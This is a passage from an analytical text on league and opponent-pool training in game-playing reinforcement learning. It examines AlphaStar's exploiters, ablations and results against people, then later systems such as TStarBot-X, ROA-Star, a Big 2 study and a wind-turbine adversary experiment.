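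This matters most for rare strategies that work very well. Suppose a main agent beats each of 400 past players in 95% of games, and then the league adds a main exploiter that the main agent beats in only 30%. Fictitious self-play would choose the newcomer in one game out of 401, so losing to it would barely lower the main agent's average win rate. Under f_hard with p = 2, the newcomer gets 33% of the PFSP games, so learning to beat it would raise that average much more. Once the main agent wins 95% of games against this player too, the share falls to one in 401. If the main agent later forgets how to beat it and the win rate drops to 50%, the share rises to 20%.

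This works only if the system detects the drop. An opponent that the learner always beats has a weight of 0 under f_hard, so training games alone would never show that the learner had started losing to it. DeepMind therefore ran extra games just to keep the table of win rates up to date. OpenAI Five's quality scores could only fall, so they did not allow such a quick correction.

Playing mostly the hardest opponents works poorly when they are far too strong, because a learner that always loses gets little indication of how to improve. DeepMind therefore used f_var for main exploiters facing past main agents, and for main agents that were struggling. Suppose a new main exploiter beats a recent main agent in 1% of games, an older version in 10% and a very early one in 50%. With p = 2, f_hard would give the recent version 48% of the games and the early one 12%. Under f_var, the recent version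 gets 3% and the early one 71%. As the exploiter improves, its games shift towards later versions.

### Why exploiters start again

An exploiter that finds a weakness has done its job once the league has a frozen copy of it. Suppose the Protoss main agent has started to neglect early scouting. A main exploiter learns to win by secretly building Photon Cannons, defensive structures that shoot, next to the main agent's base. The plan fails against anyone who expects it, but the exploiter trains against the main agents, which rarely do. Once it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, the system freezes a copy. The main agents then play against this copy often, until they learn to scout for the cannons.

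If the exploiter kept its current network, it would already be specialised in cannon attacks and might keep finding slightly better versions of the same attack. Restarting from the imitation network gives it back the wide range of openings that people use, so its next attempt is more likely to find an unrelated weakness. Starting from the main agent's network could also be a poor choice, as it seems to have been for the adversary that Tseng and colleagues started from KataGo's weights.

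Robustness also takes a long time to learn. A main exploiter trains for at most 4 billion steps before it restarts, about 22 hours at the usual speed, whereas a main agent keeps learning for all 44 days. A day may be enough to perfect one surprise attack, but probably not to prepare for every reply. League exploiters restart after only one in every four copies they add to the league, on average. This gives them longer to develop a strategy, which they need because they have to beat the whole league, including players that can already stop the common tricks.

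The results among Protoss players fit this division of labour. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, compared with around 200 among main agents alone. There are more exploiters than main agents, which allows many more combinations, but this falls well short of explaining the whole gap. An exploiter that beats the main agents can easily lose to another exploiter, and the league has no rule to prevent this.

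The exploiters are rewarded for winning, though DeepMind describes their focus in its post as helping the main agent. They help only because the system restricts whom they play and later makes the main agents play them. This design is simpler than that of the first league, where DeepMind had to give agents separate objectives to make them play differently. It also resembles the repeated attacks and defences that Tseng and colleagues later tried on KataGo, except that AlphaStar's attackers and defenders trained at the same time.

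### How human games keep strategies alive

An exploiter must be able to play a strategy that takes advantage of its opponent's weakness, and in StarCraft a network starting from random weights would have almost no chance of discovering one. It has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and learns whether it has won only after taking thousands of actions. Vinyals said in early 2019 that imitation was the only way the team had found to keep agents from settling on crude early attacks, such as sending all their workers to fight.

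The problem continues after an agent has learned to play well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent skilled with ground units. To win with air units instead, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order, then control units it has hardly ever used. A clumsy attempt loses, so training makes the next attempt less likely. DeepMind describes a vicious circle in which a sound strategy looks worse and worse because the agent has stopped practising it. A strategy can therefore disappear even if no other strategy beats it. A pool of old opponents helps only if some of them still play the strategy. If every agent in the league gives up air units early, later main agents may get no practice against skilled use of them.

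DeepMind used human games to counter this in three ways. First, before the league began, it trained a starting network for each race to predict human actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then refined these networks on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The networks could build every unit in the game, and their play varied from game to game. DeepMind repeatedly reset exploiters to these networks, which brought this variety back into the league throughout training.

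The second was a penalty applied to every agent during league training when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If people in a certain position sometimes put up a building that produces air units, and the agent has almost stopped doing so, the penalty pushes it to try the building again occasionally. If the building turns out to win games, the ordinary reward can then make it more common.

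The third was a reward for following a particular human plan. DeepMind extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each recorded game and called it z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point. In many training games, the system gave a main agent the summary of a randomly chosen human game and rewarded it for playing similarly.

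For the build order, the reward depends on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's list into the human player's. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway and then a Stargate, and the agent builds a Pylon, a Forge and then a Stargate, one substitution makes the lists match. For the rest of the summary, the system counts the entries that differ. If the human used Stalkers and Void Rays and the agent uses Stalkers and Immortals, the count is two, because the entries for Void Rays and Immortals differ. Each kind of reward applies only a quarter of the time, so in many games the agent is free to depart from the plan when something else works better.

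The third method changes self-play itself. If two copies of a network always play their usual opening, they get little practice with anything else. If the system instructs one copy to open with air units and the other to attack early on the ground, the network has to practise both plans and learn to counter them. In the first league, much of the variety came from differences in strategy between agents, so the agent that MaNa beat could lack a unit that other agents used regularly. The rebuilt league also trains each main agent to play a variety of strategies. This resembles OpenAI Five's random heroes more than its opponent pool, but the variety comes from strategies that people have used.

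That is also its main limitation. The penalty applies to exploiters as well as main agents, so a strategy that no human ever tried is hard for any of them to reach, even if it would win. The penalty and the plan rewards can also lead an agent to prefer a human habit over a move that wins slightly more often. For the games against people on StarCraft's public server, DeepMind gave the main agents no plan to follow. This was possible because the imitation networks had trained with the summary left blank a tenth of the time, and the agents had also chosen their own strategy in some of the league training.

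## AlphaStar: what the experiments measured

Rerunning the full league without one part would have taken another 44 days each time. Vinyals and colleagues instead tested the parts in smaller experiments called *ablations*, which remove or replace one component at a time. They used only Protoss against Protoss games on one map, Kairos Junction, and stopped each league run after 10 billion steps. At the usual speed, that takes a little over two days, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full league. By default, the small league held only main agents, which played half their games in self-play and half against past versions chosen by PFSP.

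Most of the results are Elo ratings, each based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of 57 test agents. Seventeen of these were trained to follow particular strategies, and the rest were the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters that the full run produced for Protoss. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's built-in Elite bot has 603. The Elo formula that Vinyals and colleagues print uses e as its base instead of the usual 10. With that base, a 400-point lead means a 73% win rate rather than the usual 91%.

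### Strength and memory under four ways of choosing opponents

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, all equally likely (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced a far stronger agent than either method that used only past versions. Adding PFSP to self-play gained another 21 points, which would mean winning 51% to 53% of direct games, depending on the conversion formula. The published chart shows one value per method and no spread across repeated training runs, so a second run might well reverse the order of the top two.

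The last column measures forgetting. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, then averaged these rates over the run. Under self-play, some past version typically won slightly more than half its games against the current agent. Mixing in past opponents raised the agent's average lowest win rate by 25 percentage points.

An agent can have a high rating and a poor memory because the rating depends on its results against all the test agents together, while the memory measure depends on its single worst result. Suppose a self-play agent wins 85% of its games against each of nine past versions and 46% against the tenth. It has a higher average win rate (81%) than an agent that wins 71% against each of the ten, but its worst result is much lower.

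The test agents also came from other training runs. If an agent has forgotten how to stop one attack, its rating falls only if a test agent uses that attack. If two of the 57 do, and the agent now loses every game to them instead of half, its average win rate falls by less than two percentage points. Self-play also supplies an opponent of exactly the right strength in every game, which speeds up learning and matters a great deal in a two-day run. Over 44 days, forgetting would have had more time to weaken the agent, and the gap in strength between self-play and the mixed method might have been larger.

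FSP's 69% is less impressive than it looks because the agent was beating its own earlier versions, which were weak. The wrestling experiments described earlier showed that a learner can forget little because it has learned little. Slow progress can also lower the figure, since an agent that has hardly changed since its last saved copy wins only about half its games against that copy. Slow progress probably doesn't explain self-play's 46%, given how strong that agent became.

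Choosing PFSP over FSP makes less difference than including self-play, but it still helps. In a more detailed comparison, Vinyals and colleagues found that PFSP produced a stronger and less exploitable population than FSP, and a final agent that did better against its own league. The experiments therefore support the view that self-play provides most of the agents' strength and that training against past opponents does the most to prevent forgetting. They provide little evidence about cycling in particular, because an agent can lose to an old version through either cycling or forgetting.

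### What the exploiters added

| Members of the league | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo column rates only the main agents. Adding main exploiters to the league raised their Elo by 153 points, and adding league exploiters raised it by another 131, so practice against specialists made the main agents stronger against other opponents too. Part of the second gain may come from familiarity, because 20 of the 57 test agents were league exploiters. Adding exploiters also meant training more agents, which took more computation. Vinyals and colleagues report no run that used the same computation for more main agents or longer training, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the exploiters' role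 and how much from their additional games.

*Relative population performance* compares whole populations. It is the expected result when two of them play each other and each picks its members in the best possible proportions. Suppose a league with one main agent and one exploiter faces a rival league of two players, X and Y. The table gives the first league's win rates.

| | Against X | Against Y |
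|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 90% | 30% |
| Exploiter | 40% | 60% |

The first league wins 30% of games if it always sends its main agent, because the rival then sends Y, and 40% if it always sends its exploiter, because the rival then sends X. It does better by mixing the two. If it sends the main agent in a share p of games, it wins 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) against X and 0.3p + 0.6(1 − p) against Y. Both equal 52.5% when p is a quarter, so the rival can't push the result any lower. The first league can't do better than 52.5% if the rival sends X three-eighths of the time and Y the rest, because both members of the first league then win exactly 52.5%. The relative population performance is therefore 52.5%.

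Written for leagues A and B, the measure is

RPP = pᵀ P q

where P is the table of A's win rates against B, and p and q are the proportions in which A and B use their members at the Nash equilibrium. Adding a second copy of the exploiter to league A would leave the result at 52.5%, whereas a plain average over all pairings would change. The measure therefore can't rise just because a league has many similar members.

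In the example, the exploiter raised the score from 30% to 52.5% although the main agent played no better. Part of the rise from 6% to 62% in DeepMind's experiment may also have come from adding exploiters rather than from better main agents. Leagues with exploiters could use them in the mixture, but DeepMind sent only main agents to play people. At the equilibrium, no single member can win more than the league's score against the rival's mixture, so a main agent playing alone against that mixture would win at most 62%, and possibly much less.

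The 6% for main agents alone means that some mixture of opponents beat every main agent in that league in at least 94% of games. Each of those agents therefore had an exploitability of at least 0.88 on the scale used earlier for rock-paper-scissors. The same agents had the best Elo and the best memory in the first table of this section. So an agent can comfortably beat all its past versions and still lose almost every game to a population it hasn't played.

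Vinyals and colleagues do not state which population the three leagues faced. A different population might have beaten the largest league, so its 62% can't show that it was hard to exploit. The 6% still proves a serious weakness, whoever the opponents were.

### Human games and limits on speed

Removing the human data lowered Elo far more than removing the exploiters did. An agent trained from a random start reached an Elo of 149, below the built-in Very Easy bot's 418. The imitation network reached 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with no other use of human games raised that only to 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and then adding the rewards for following human plans raised it to 1,540.

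The penalty alone therefore added 380 points, more than the two kinds of exploiter together. This fits DeepMind's explanation that agents abandon sound strategies they have stopped practising, since agents can't learn to counter a strategy that no agent in their league still plays. But the comparison somewhat favours human data, because the test agents had all started from human games and an agent trained on such games was better prepared to face them. Two days is also a short time to learn StarCraft from scratch.

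Limiting the speed of play also helped. The agent scored 1,540 at DeepMind's chosen limit and only 4 points less at half that limit. It scored 1,419 at a quarter of the limit and 1,145 at a tenth. The score fell to 1,411 when the limit was doubled and to 1,392 when it was removed. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent spends more of its training on perfecting its control of units and less on learning varied strategies. TLO, the professional who lost to AlphaStar in December 2018 and later advised DeepMind, described the same effect in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. He said that before the limits, the agents often favoured one unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and that a greater range of strategies appeared soon after DeepMind introduced the limits.

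The remaining ablations tested the learner itself. Improvements to the network's design raised the imitation network's win rate against the Elite bot from 0% to 87%, and it would have been 96% without the camera view. In other tests, an agent trained against a fixed mixture of ten league exploiters, so changes in the opponents could not affect the results. Two additions to the learning algorithm raised the average win rate in these tests from 49% to 82%. The average was 22% when the part of the network that predicts the winner was not given information about the opponent's units during training. A league of weak learners might have shown little benefit from exploiters, because a main agent must be able to learn a defence against the attacks they find.

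### Signs of cycling in the full run

DeepMind had no second run of the full league to compare with. Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycling and forgetting in around 130 million games between the league's players.

The cycle counts mentioned earlier, about 3 million with at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents only, come from these games. The 300 Protoss players alone could form at most about 1.1 million such cycles, so the first count presumably covers all three races. A league of 900 players contains about 121 million trios. One copy every 11 hours would make about 285 of the players main agents. If that estimate is right, a trio that included an exploiter was nearly 500 times as likely to form a cycle as a trio of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters.

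That is good evidence that the main agents did not cycle on a large scale, but it doesn't exclude milder cycles. The 70% threshold for each win in a cycle would exclude the earlier three-player example, where A beat C in 60% of games. Main agents also trained against their own predecessors throughout, so they had direct practice in avoiding the losses this test measures.

At each point in the run, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of existing players that was hardest to exploit. Most of its weight fell on recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and had dropped out completely five days later, because newer agents were better in every respect that mattered. If the league had only been cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, old players would have stayed in the mixture.

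A league can still be cycling even when its Nash mixture consists of recent players. For example, it could move from rock to paper to scissors and back, with each new player also more skilful than all the earlier ones. Once the skill gap is large enough, the newest rock would beat every old paper, so only the latest few players would have weight in the mixture. This kind of cycling would be much less harmful, since the league would also be getting stronger.

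The main exploiters' Elo ratings against the whole league fell as the run went on, although they were trained for the same purpose and from the same starting network each time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But these ratings don't isolate the exploiters' success against the main agents. An exploiter that has to resort to a narrower trick may still beat the main agents but lose to the rest of the league, which would lower its rating.

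Even if the exploiters were failing more often, each trained for at most about 22 hours before restarting, or 2% of a main agent's training time. The adversary trained to beat KataGo used 10% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. A comparable attack on a main agent would have needed more than four days without a restart. Vinyals and colleagues report no such attack on the frozen final agents, although it would have been the most direct test of whether the league had worked.

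### Seventeen strategies kept out of the league

All these signs come from games among players that had trained in the same league. To test the main agents against opponents they had never trained against, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents separately, without exploiters. Each had a fixed plan from a hand-picked set, such as a cannon rush (a surprise attack with Photon Cannons) or early flying units. A main agent was counted as beating a validation agent if it won more than 80 of 160 games.

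The share of validation agents that the main agents beat rose steadily over the 44 days, which is the paper's best evidence that league training helped against opponents outside the league. The caption to the published graph reverses the measure, but the graph's axis and the main text both show that the main agents improved.

The test is still fairly easy. With only 17 opponents, beating one more raises the score by six percentage points, and winning 81 games against an opponent counts as much as winning all 160. The validation agents followed plans similar to those people already use. The main agents had studied nearly a million human games and practised human plans themselves, so most of the ideas they faced were familiar even though the opponents were new. The validation agents also weren't trained to look for weaknesses in the main agents. The KataGo results showed that a program can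 handle every ordinary strategy and still lose to an opponent trained to do that.

### Ninety games on the public server

DeepMind also tested AlphaStar against people on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, which matches players of similar strength. It entered three versions: the imitation networks, the main agents after 27 days in the league, and the final agents after 44 days. The imitation networks had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The 27-day agents were in the top 0.5%. The final agents placed above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

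| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

Each rating is based on thirty games and has a standard error of roughly 130 to 150 points by DeepMind's formula. The Protoss agent was probably stronger than the Zerg agent, but the Terran agent's position between them is uncertain, and there are too few games against each race to rank those results. The agents' general level is not in doubt, because an agent that had only cycled through strategies since the imitation stage could not have gained over 2,000 points against people who had never been part of its training.

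The rating is much weaker evidence of how easily a determined opponent could beat AlphaStar. DeepMind entered the program under anonymous accounts, and its opponents had agreed only that they might meet it. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players identified it after 50 games because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then switched accounts regularly to keep it anonymous. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to measure strength under stable conditions, and they state that the games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

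Keeping AlphaStar's identity secret made its rating fairer, since human players on Battle.net often use anonymous accounts too. But people had found repeatable ways to beat OpenAI's bots when everybody knew the opponent, could play it again and could share what they learned, and the secrecy removed those conditions.

On the server, AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps then in use, the ones it had trained on. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Smithsonian Magazine that people adapt to new maps much faster, and compared the players AlphaStar beat to benchwarmers in professional basketball. There is also a dispute about how much of the rating reflects strategy. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, analysed the published replays and found that the Protoss agent made about 182 effective actions per minute, compared with 154 for its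 opponents. Liu estimates that the agent made 58% more than its opponents when camera movements are excluded, and it never selected the wrong unit in a crowded fight. TLO considered the match conditions fair, and the agents' peak speeds were lower than those of people. But if precise control won some of the games, the rating overstates how well AlphaStar handled unfamiliar plans.

### How people beat it

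The final agents lost 29 of their 90 games. In one of the losses Liu describes, the opponent used a variation on the cannon rush, a strategy that DeepMind had included among its validation agents. AlphaStar had learned the standard defence, which is to send workers to destroy the buildings before they are finished, and this worked against the usual form of the attack. But this opponent put up two Pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them, which separated the workers so they couldn't attack together. The workers didn't destroy the cannon in time, and AlphaStar lost.

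Another opponent was close to defeat when he began to use Battlecruisers, large Terran warships that can teleport. They kept appearing in AlphaStar's bases, killing workers and leaving. AlphaStar did not find a way to stop them, and eventually flew its unarmed Overlords into them. In a third game, AlphaStar's army had a population of 135 against 38 when each side attacked the other's base. The human player destroyed buildings faster and protected his own, while AlphaStar's soldiers wandered around the map. AlphaStar lost because a player is defeated when their last building is destroyed, whatever the size of their army.

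Some failures went on for minutes. When a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack while invisible, AlphaStar's army repeatedly advanced and retreated. AlphaStar could have built a unit that reveals invisible enemies, but didn't. Elsewhere, its troops milled about in front of a wall of buildings that they could have attacked. The agents were good at closing gaps in their own walls, though, and Rock Paper Shotgun reports that Vinyals credited the exploiters in particular, because an exploiter would probably slip through any gap. Exploiters often attacked weak walls, so the main agents learned to repair them, as the league was designed to make them do. This may also explain the uneven results. If few league members relied on Lurkers or Battlecruiser raids, the main agents got little training against them.

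Liu blames the agents' inability to reason from the rules of the game. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a November 2019 forum post by a long-time StarCraft viewer, similarly complains that AlphaStar had no decent response to strategies that its league had not developed. The two explanations are compatible, since a player who can reason needs fewer examples. The post also argues that the league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so the Terran and Protoss agents lacked practice against Zerg players who build up for a long game. The Battle.net results don't support this claim about the Terran and Protoss agents. The Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg players and the Terran agent won 10 of 15, although some of those opponents may not have tried to play a long game.

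The first half has better support. Liu found that the Zerg agent opened in nearly the same way in 28 of its 30 games, with a quick second base followed by a Ravager attack, and that the Protoss agent repeated its own opening against every race. Training had exposed the main agents to many plans, but each chose almost the same one every time when DeepMind let them choose freely. Liu's explanation is that each agent learned a best response to a mixture of opponents, and a best response need not be varied. For example, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, until that opponent notices and adapts.

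These replays show real weaknesses, but not how reliably players could exploit them. Liu selected striking games, most of the opponents presumably didn't know whom they were playing, and nobody repeated the same trick against the same agent to see how often it worked. In comments DeepMind published with the results, MaNa, who had beaten the January prototype, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. To find out how often he could win by exploiting them, he would have needed a long series against one frozen agent, with time between games to study the replays.

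## Later systems: where opponent pools and exploiters helped and where they did not

AlphaStar's league used 3,072 of Google's TPU cores for 44 days, more than most research groups could afford. Teams that rebuilt it with less computing power had to find out which parts still worked, and made some comparisons that DeepMind had not. Other researchers have since used smaller games, where they could train the same kind of agent several times against different opponents.

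### A league on a thirtieth of the computation

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a rebuild of AlphaStar at Tencent that played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. Its learners processed data about one-thirtieth as fast as AlphaStar's. The team first copied DeepMind's league design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept improving, but in several repeated runs the main agent settled within days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches, both basic ground units. The league as a whole used few of the game's units and upgrades.

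Weak exploiters were a large part of the problem, because an exploiter that can't beat the main agent puts no pressure on it to change its usual attack. AlphaStar's main exploiters could train for 4 billion steps before restarting. On Tencent's hardware that would have taken more than ten days, so the league would have gained new players very slowly. With shorter periods, the exploiters restarted before they had caught up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as the run went on. They also started from a weaker imitation network than DeepMind's, which had reached the Diamond level on Battle.net. Tencent's lost some of its games to players one level lower.

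Han and colleagues responded by giving six exploiters different starting points. For each exploiter, they trained a separate copy of the imitation network further on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers.

Tencent also let exploiters keep some of what they had learned. An exploiter due to restart could continue from a stored version that beat the current main agent in 20% to 50% of games. If several qualified, it took the one closest to 50%, and if none did, it went back to its imitation network. The team had also tried always continuing from the most successful version, but this could fill the league with strong exploiters that all played alike. AlphaStar got its variety from frequent restarts, but Tencent could not run as many, so it put more of the variety into the starting networks.

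Two further changes affected the main agent directly. A few hand-written rules pushed it towards sensible responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. A penalty kept its play in the first four minutes of a game close to how it had played about twelve hours earlier in training.

To compare these changes, the team ran each league for a week on the same hardware. The main agent had 32 GPUs in both the AlphaStar copy and the new league. The other 64 training GPUs were split among four exploiters in the copy and eight in the new league, so the extra exploiters did not add computation, unlike in DeepMind's experiment. Measured by relative population performance, the new main agents were clearly stronger than the copy's, but the new league as a whole was only slightly stronger. The hand-written rules helped a little, and the penalty raised both scores a great deal. Better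 opponents therefore helped, but part of the problem that looked like a shortage of good opponents was that the learner improved too slowly.

The full run lasted 57 days. Its main agents won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players, though without AlphaStar's restriction to a camera view. They also adapted their armies to the opponent, building Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and Overseers, which reveal invisible units, against Lurkers. AlphaStar had failed to find such an answer in the Lurker game described earlier. But the hand-written rules encouraged both responses, so they are weak evidence of what the agents learned from the league itself.

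### Exploiters with assigned plans

Another Tencent team gave its exploiters plans to follow, which AlphaStar's exploiters did not have. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ROA-Star, a Protoss system trained with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The team extracted 193 plans from human games, in the same form as the summaries that AlphaStar's main agents followed. On most restarts, an exploiter received one of these plans and kept it until its next restart.

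Half the restarts produced an explorative exploiter, which began from the imitation network and practised a plan that the main agent executed badly. This brought neglected strategies into the league. Another 30% produced an exploitative exploiter, which began as a copy of the current main agent and practised one of the plans with which the main agent won most often. The remaining 20% produced exploiters with no plan, like AlphaStar's.

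Rewarding an exploiter for following a rare plan was difficult. AlphaStar's reward was based on edit distance, so agents could collect much of it by building the common items in a plan and skipping the few that made it work. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded explorative exploiters for each correct item only up to the first mistake, and pushed them towards the item they had missed. In tests on six rarely used plans, exploiters that had built everything else correctly went on to build the last item in 50% to 80% of cases with the new method, but never with AlphaStar's reward.

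ROA-Star also added a network, trained on human games, that estimates what the opponent is building out of sight. All the agents received its estimates and earned a reward when their scouting made the estimates more accurate.

The team trained several versions for five days each, using the same amount of computation, then had their main agents play one another. The table lists each final agent's worst result.

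| Training method | Lowest win rate against the other main agents |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| Exploiters given random plans | 12% |
| Estimates of the opponent's strategy, no plans for exploiters | 19% |
| Exploiters given chosen plans | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with chosen plans and estimates | 50% |

Even random plans seem to have helped, and choosing the plans helped more. In a separate comparison, a league with both kinds of planned exploiter did better than one with only the explorative kind. Starting some exploiters from the main agent's network therefore seems to have been useful here, although a similar start slowed the search for KataGo's weakness. The difference may be that these exploiters were refining a human plan, while the Go adversary had to discover an attack that KataGo's network rated as hopeless.

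After ten days, the team tested the main agents from ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy against every player in both leagues. The ROA-Star agent's lowest win rate against any single player was 44%, and the copy's was 1%. In relative population performance, the ROA-Star league scored 78% against the copy's 22%.

Tencent's copy shows that an agent can still be easy to beat when its exploiters are failing, which casts doubt on DeepMind's reading of its main exploiters' falling ratings as a sign of robust main agents. The copy's exploiters also became less effective against their main agent, yet that agent lost 99% of its games against at least one player in the two leagues, which gives it an exploitability of at least 0.98. DeepMind's main exploiters may have been better at finding weaknesses, since they had ten times as many steps before restarting as those in the copy.

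ROA-Star's 44% calls for similar caution because many of the test players came from its own league. Its main agent had trained against them, and none had trained against the frozen ten-day agent.

### Twenty games each against professionals

The professionals who played ROA-Star had advantages that MaNa lacked against AlphaStar. Three of them, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, each played twenty games against one agent that had finished 50 days of training. They played ten games, waited a week, then played ten more, and could study replays during the breaks. The team encouraged them to look for weaknesses in different ways. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

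ROA-Star won 10 games against Jieshi, 12 against Cyan and 10 against MacSed, for a total of 32 wins in 60 games. In two shorter matches against herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss professional, it won three games and lost two.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could keep beating the agent. The totals support that, but ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It won at least three of its first five games against each of the three players, so it won at most seven of the remaining fifteen against Jieshi, and likewise against MacSed. Twenty games may have been too few to show where the decline would stop. Even so, this is a much harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games on the public server.

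### When old opponents cost more than they give

Every training game against an old version is one the learner could have played against a stronger opponent. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, measured this drawback in a four-player card game. Each player starts with 13 cards, and the first to get rid of them all wins. Players can't see each other's hands, and on each turn they either beat the last combination played or pass.

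Patwa trained agents with PPO and with Monte Carlo Q, a method that learns to predict the final score from each possible move. Each run lasted 320,000 games and took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. Agents trained against the current version of themselves, a mixture that included up to 20 stored versions, or a scripted player called Smart. After training, each agent played 1,000 games against three copies of Smart and 1,000 against three copies of a simpler script, Greedy. An agent no better than its opponents would win 25% of its games.

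| Opponents in training | PPO against Smart | PPO against Greedy | Monte Carlo Q against Smart | Monte Carlo Q against Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 43.5% | 64.8% | 32.5% | 50.2% |
| Stored versions included | 40.6% | 61.6% | 28.8% | 44.1% |
| Smart only | 37.8% | 55.4% | 29.9% | 46.7% |

Training against the current version gave the best result in every column. When Smart was the test opponent, it even beat training against Smart. Patwa suggests that a scripted opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the learner sees too few others. Stored versions offer more variety, but the learner spends many games on mistakes it already knows how to exploit. PFSP might have reduced this waste.

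The evidence that training against stored versions hurt the learner is weaker than it looks in the table. Chance alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points between two such win rates, so neither comparison against Smart is decisive. Each kind of training was also run only once. More importantly, the learner got training data only from seats held by the current version. If stored versions held three of the four seats, it got about a quarter as much data from the same number of games as when the current version held all four. The pool may have done worse largely for that reason.

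None of Patwa's tests measured forgetting, because the finished agents did not play their own earlier versions. Training against stored versions could have reduced forgetting with little effect on strength, as it did in AlphaStar's short experiments.

Old opponents can become worth including over a longer run. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play single badminton rallies in a physical simulation. For the first 3 million steps, they mostly played a small set of recent versions, with a scripted opponent in 5% of games. Agents that continued this way stopped improving at about 3 million steps, while those that switched to a broader mixture improved until somewhere between 5 and 6 million. In the broader mixture, 70% of opponents came from the whole earlier history, with newer versions more likely, 20% were recent versions, and 10% were scripted.

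Five independent runs of each schedule support the difference, although individual runs varied a good deal. Ding interprets the early plateau as possible overfitting to a narrow style of play. The broader mixture also doubled the share of scripted opponents, so old versions may not account for all of the difference. The ratings also came from matches against stored versions from the same line of training, a test that agents were better prepared for if they had practised against many old versions. Those agents may have no similar advantage against opponents from outside that line.

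The badminton and card-game results needn't conflict. Early in training, the agent improves quickly, so almost any old version is far too weak an opponent. Once improvement slows, the agent learns little new from playing its current version, and an old version with a different style can again expose a mistake.

### What a pool leaves out

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, mentioned earlier, compared three ways of training a controller for two turbines against an adversary that falsifies the controller's sensor readings. In two, the controller and adversary took turns training, with 250,000 steps per round. In the third, both learned at the same time.

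| Training regime | Adversaries the controller faced | What it forgot |
|---|---|---|
| Latest adversary only | The one from the previous round | Random sensor noise in round 6; accurate sensors in round 9 |
| Pool | All earlier adversaries and random noise, each equally likely | Accurate sensors after round 8 |
| Simultaneous training | The current one | No late loss; an early dip, then slow recovery |

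For most of the run, the pool produced the best controllers under both accurate sensors and random noise, but late in the run it failed with accurate sensors. The description of the pool lists old adversaries and random noise but no games without errors. If it had none, the pool gave the controller no direct practice in the turbines' normal condition.

However, the pool did not produce the most robust controller. The researchers tested the best controller from each regime, along with one trained only on random noise, against the strongest adversaries. In its worst case, the controller from the latest-adversary regime still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply faced the wind, while the noise-trained controller produced 39% less. The pool may have spread its training too thinly. By the tenth round, an equal draw would give each adversary only about 25,000 of the 250,000 steps,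 and some of the older adversaries were weak.

This ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Each regime was trained only once, and the paper warns that other random seeds will "almost certainly yield different results". The tests used only five wind conditions. The paper is also inconsistent about when the latest-adversary regime had its worst result with accurate sensors, giving round 9 in one passage and round 4 in another.

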